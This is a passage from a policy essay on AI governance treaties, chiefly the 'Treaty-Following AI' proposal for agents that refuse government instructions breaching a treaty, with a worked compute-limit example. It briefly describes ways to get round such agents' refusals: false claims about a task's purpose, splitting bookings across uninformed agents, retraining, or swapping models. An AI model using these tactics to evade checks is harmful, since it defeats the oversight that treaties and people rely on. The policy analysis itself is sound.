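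The council, which the draft superintelligence agreement would use, could act fastest, but a government whose companies were profiting from an outdated limit could refuse to lower it. States could instead specify in the original text that the limit halves every eight months unless both powers vote to pause. If they deadlocked, the limit would keep falling. The schedule might prove too fast or too slow, but a wrong rate seems easier to correct than a fixed limit.

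### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

Another proposal would build compliance into AI itself. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper on the Institute for Law & AI's website, concerns AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. A treaty-following agent would obey its government's instructions unless they required it to violate a particular treaty. States would draft that treaty knowing that agents would have to apply it, and each would deploy only agents designed to follow it.

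Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁵ operations, and a ministry tells its agent to book data-centre time for three runs of 4 × 10²⁴ operations, each continuing from the model the last one produced. Each run is below the limit, but together they use 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The agent has to decide whether to count them as one run or three. If it counts them as one, it refuses to make the third booking.

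*Treaty-Following AI* considers two ways to settle such questions. The agent could apply the normal rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a reader gives words their ordinary meaning in good faith, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Here the purpose strongly suggests that the three runs count as one. Or the states could write special interpretation rules and set up a body to rule on disputes. The paper also recommends treating what an agent does as the act of the state that deployed it, so that a government couldn't blame its software for a violation. It says the agent need not be made a legal person.

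If it worked, inspectors might not have to watch everything a government did with its agents, and the agents would be harder to use for finding loopholes. A notice period would also be more effective, because the agents would keep refusing until the state had lawfully left the treaty. To prepare any sooner, the state would have to replace them.

The most serious objection is that a government could run a different agent. The paper calls the commitment "verifiable", but inspectors would have to know which models were running on a rival's chips, including military chips, and the tools for that are still immature. A little extra training could also remove an agent's refusals. The paper leaves agents run by private companies for later work, so a state might get around the commitment by hiring a contractor.

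Agents are also fairly easy to fool. Scher and colleagues point out that people can already get AI models to do things their developers tried to prevent. An official could tell the agent that the three runs were for unrelated weather models, or give each booking to a separate agent that had no information about the others.

Countries would also still disagree about how to interpret the agreement. If each country trained its own agents, it could train them to read unclear clauses in its favour. A joint body could prevent this by publishing rulings for all agents to follow, but the United States and China have avoided that kind of outside judge. An army would be especially reluctant to depend on agents that might refuse a wartime order because of a disputed clause.

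Export licensing would be a safer place to try the idea. An agent could refuse to approve a shipment that a treaty prohibited, and an official could review the refusal before it delayed the shipment by more than a few days.
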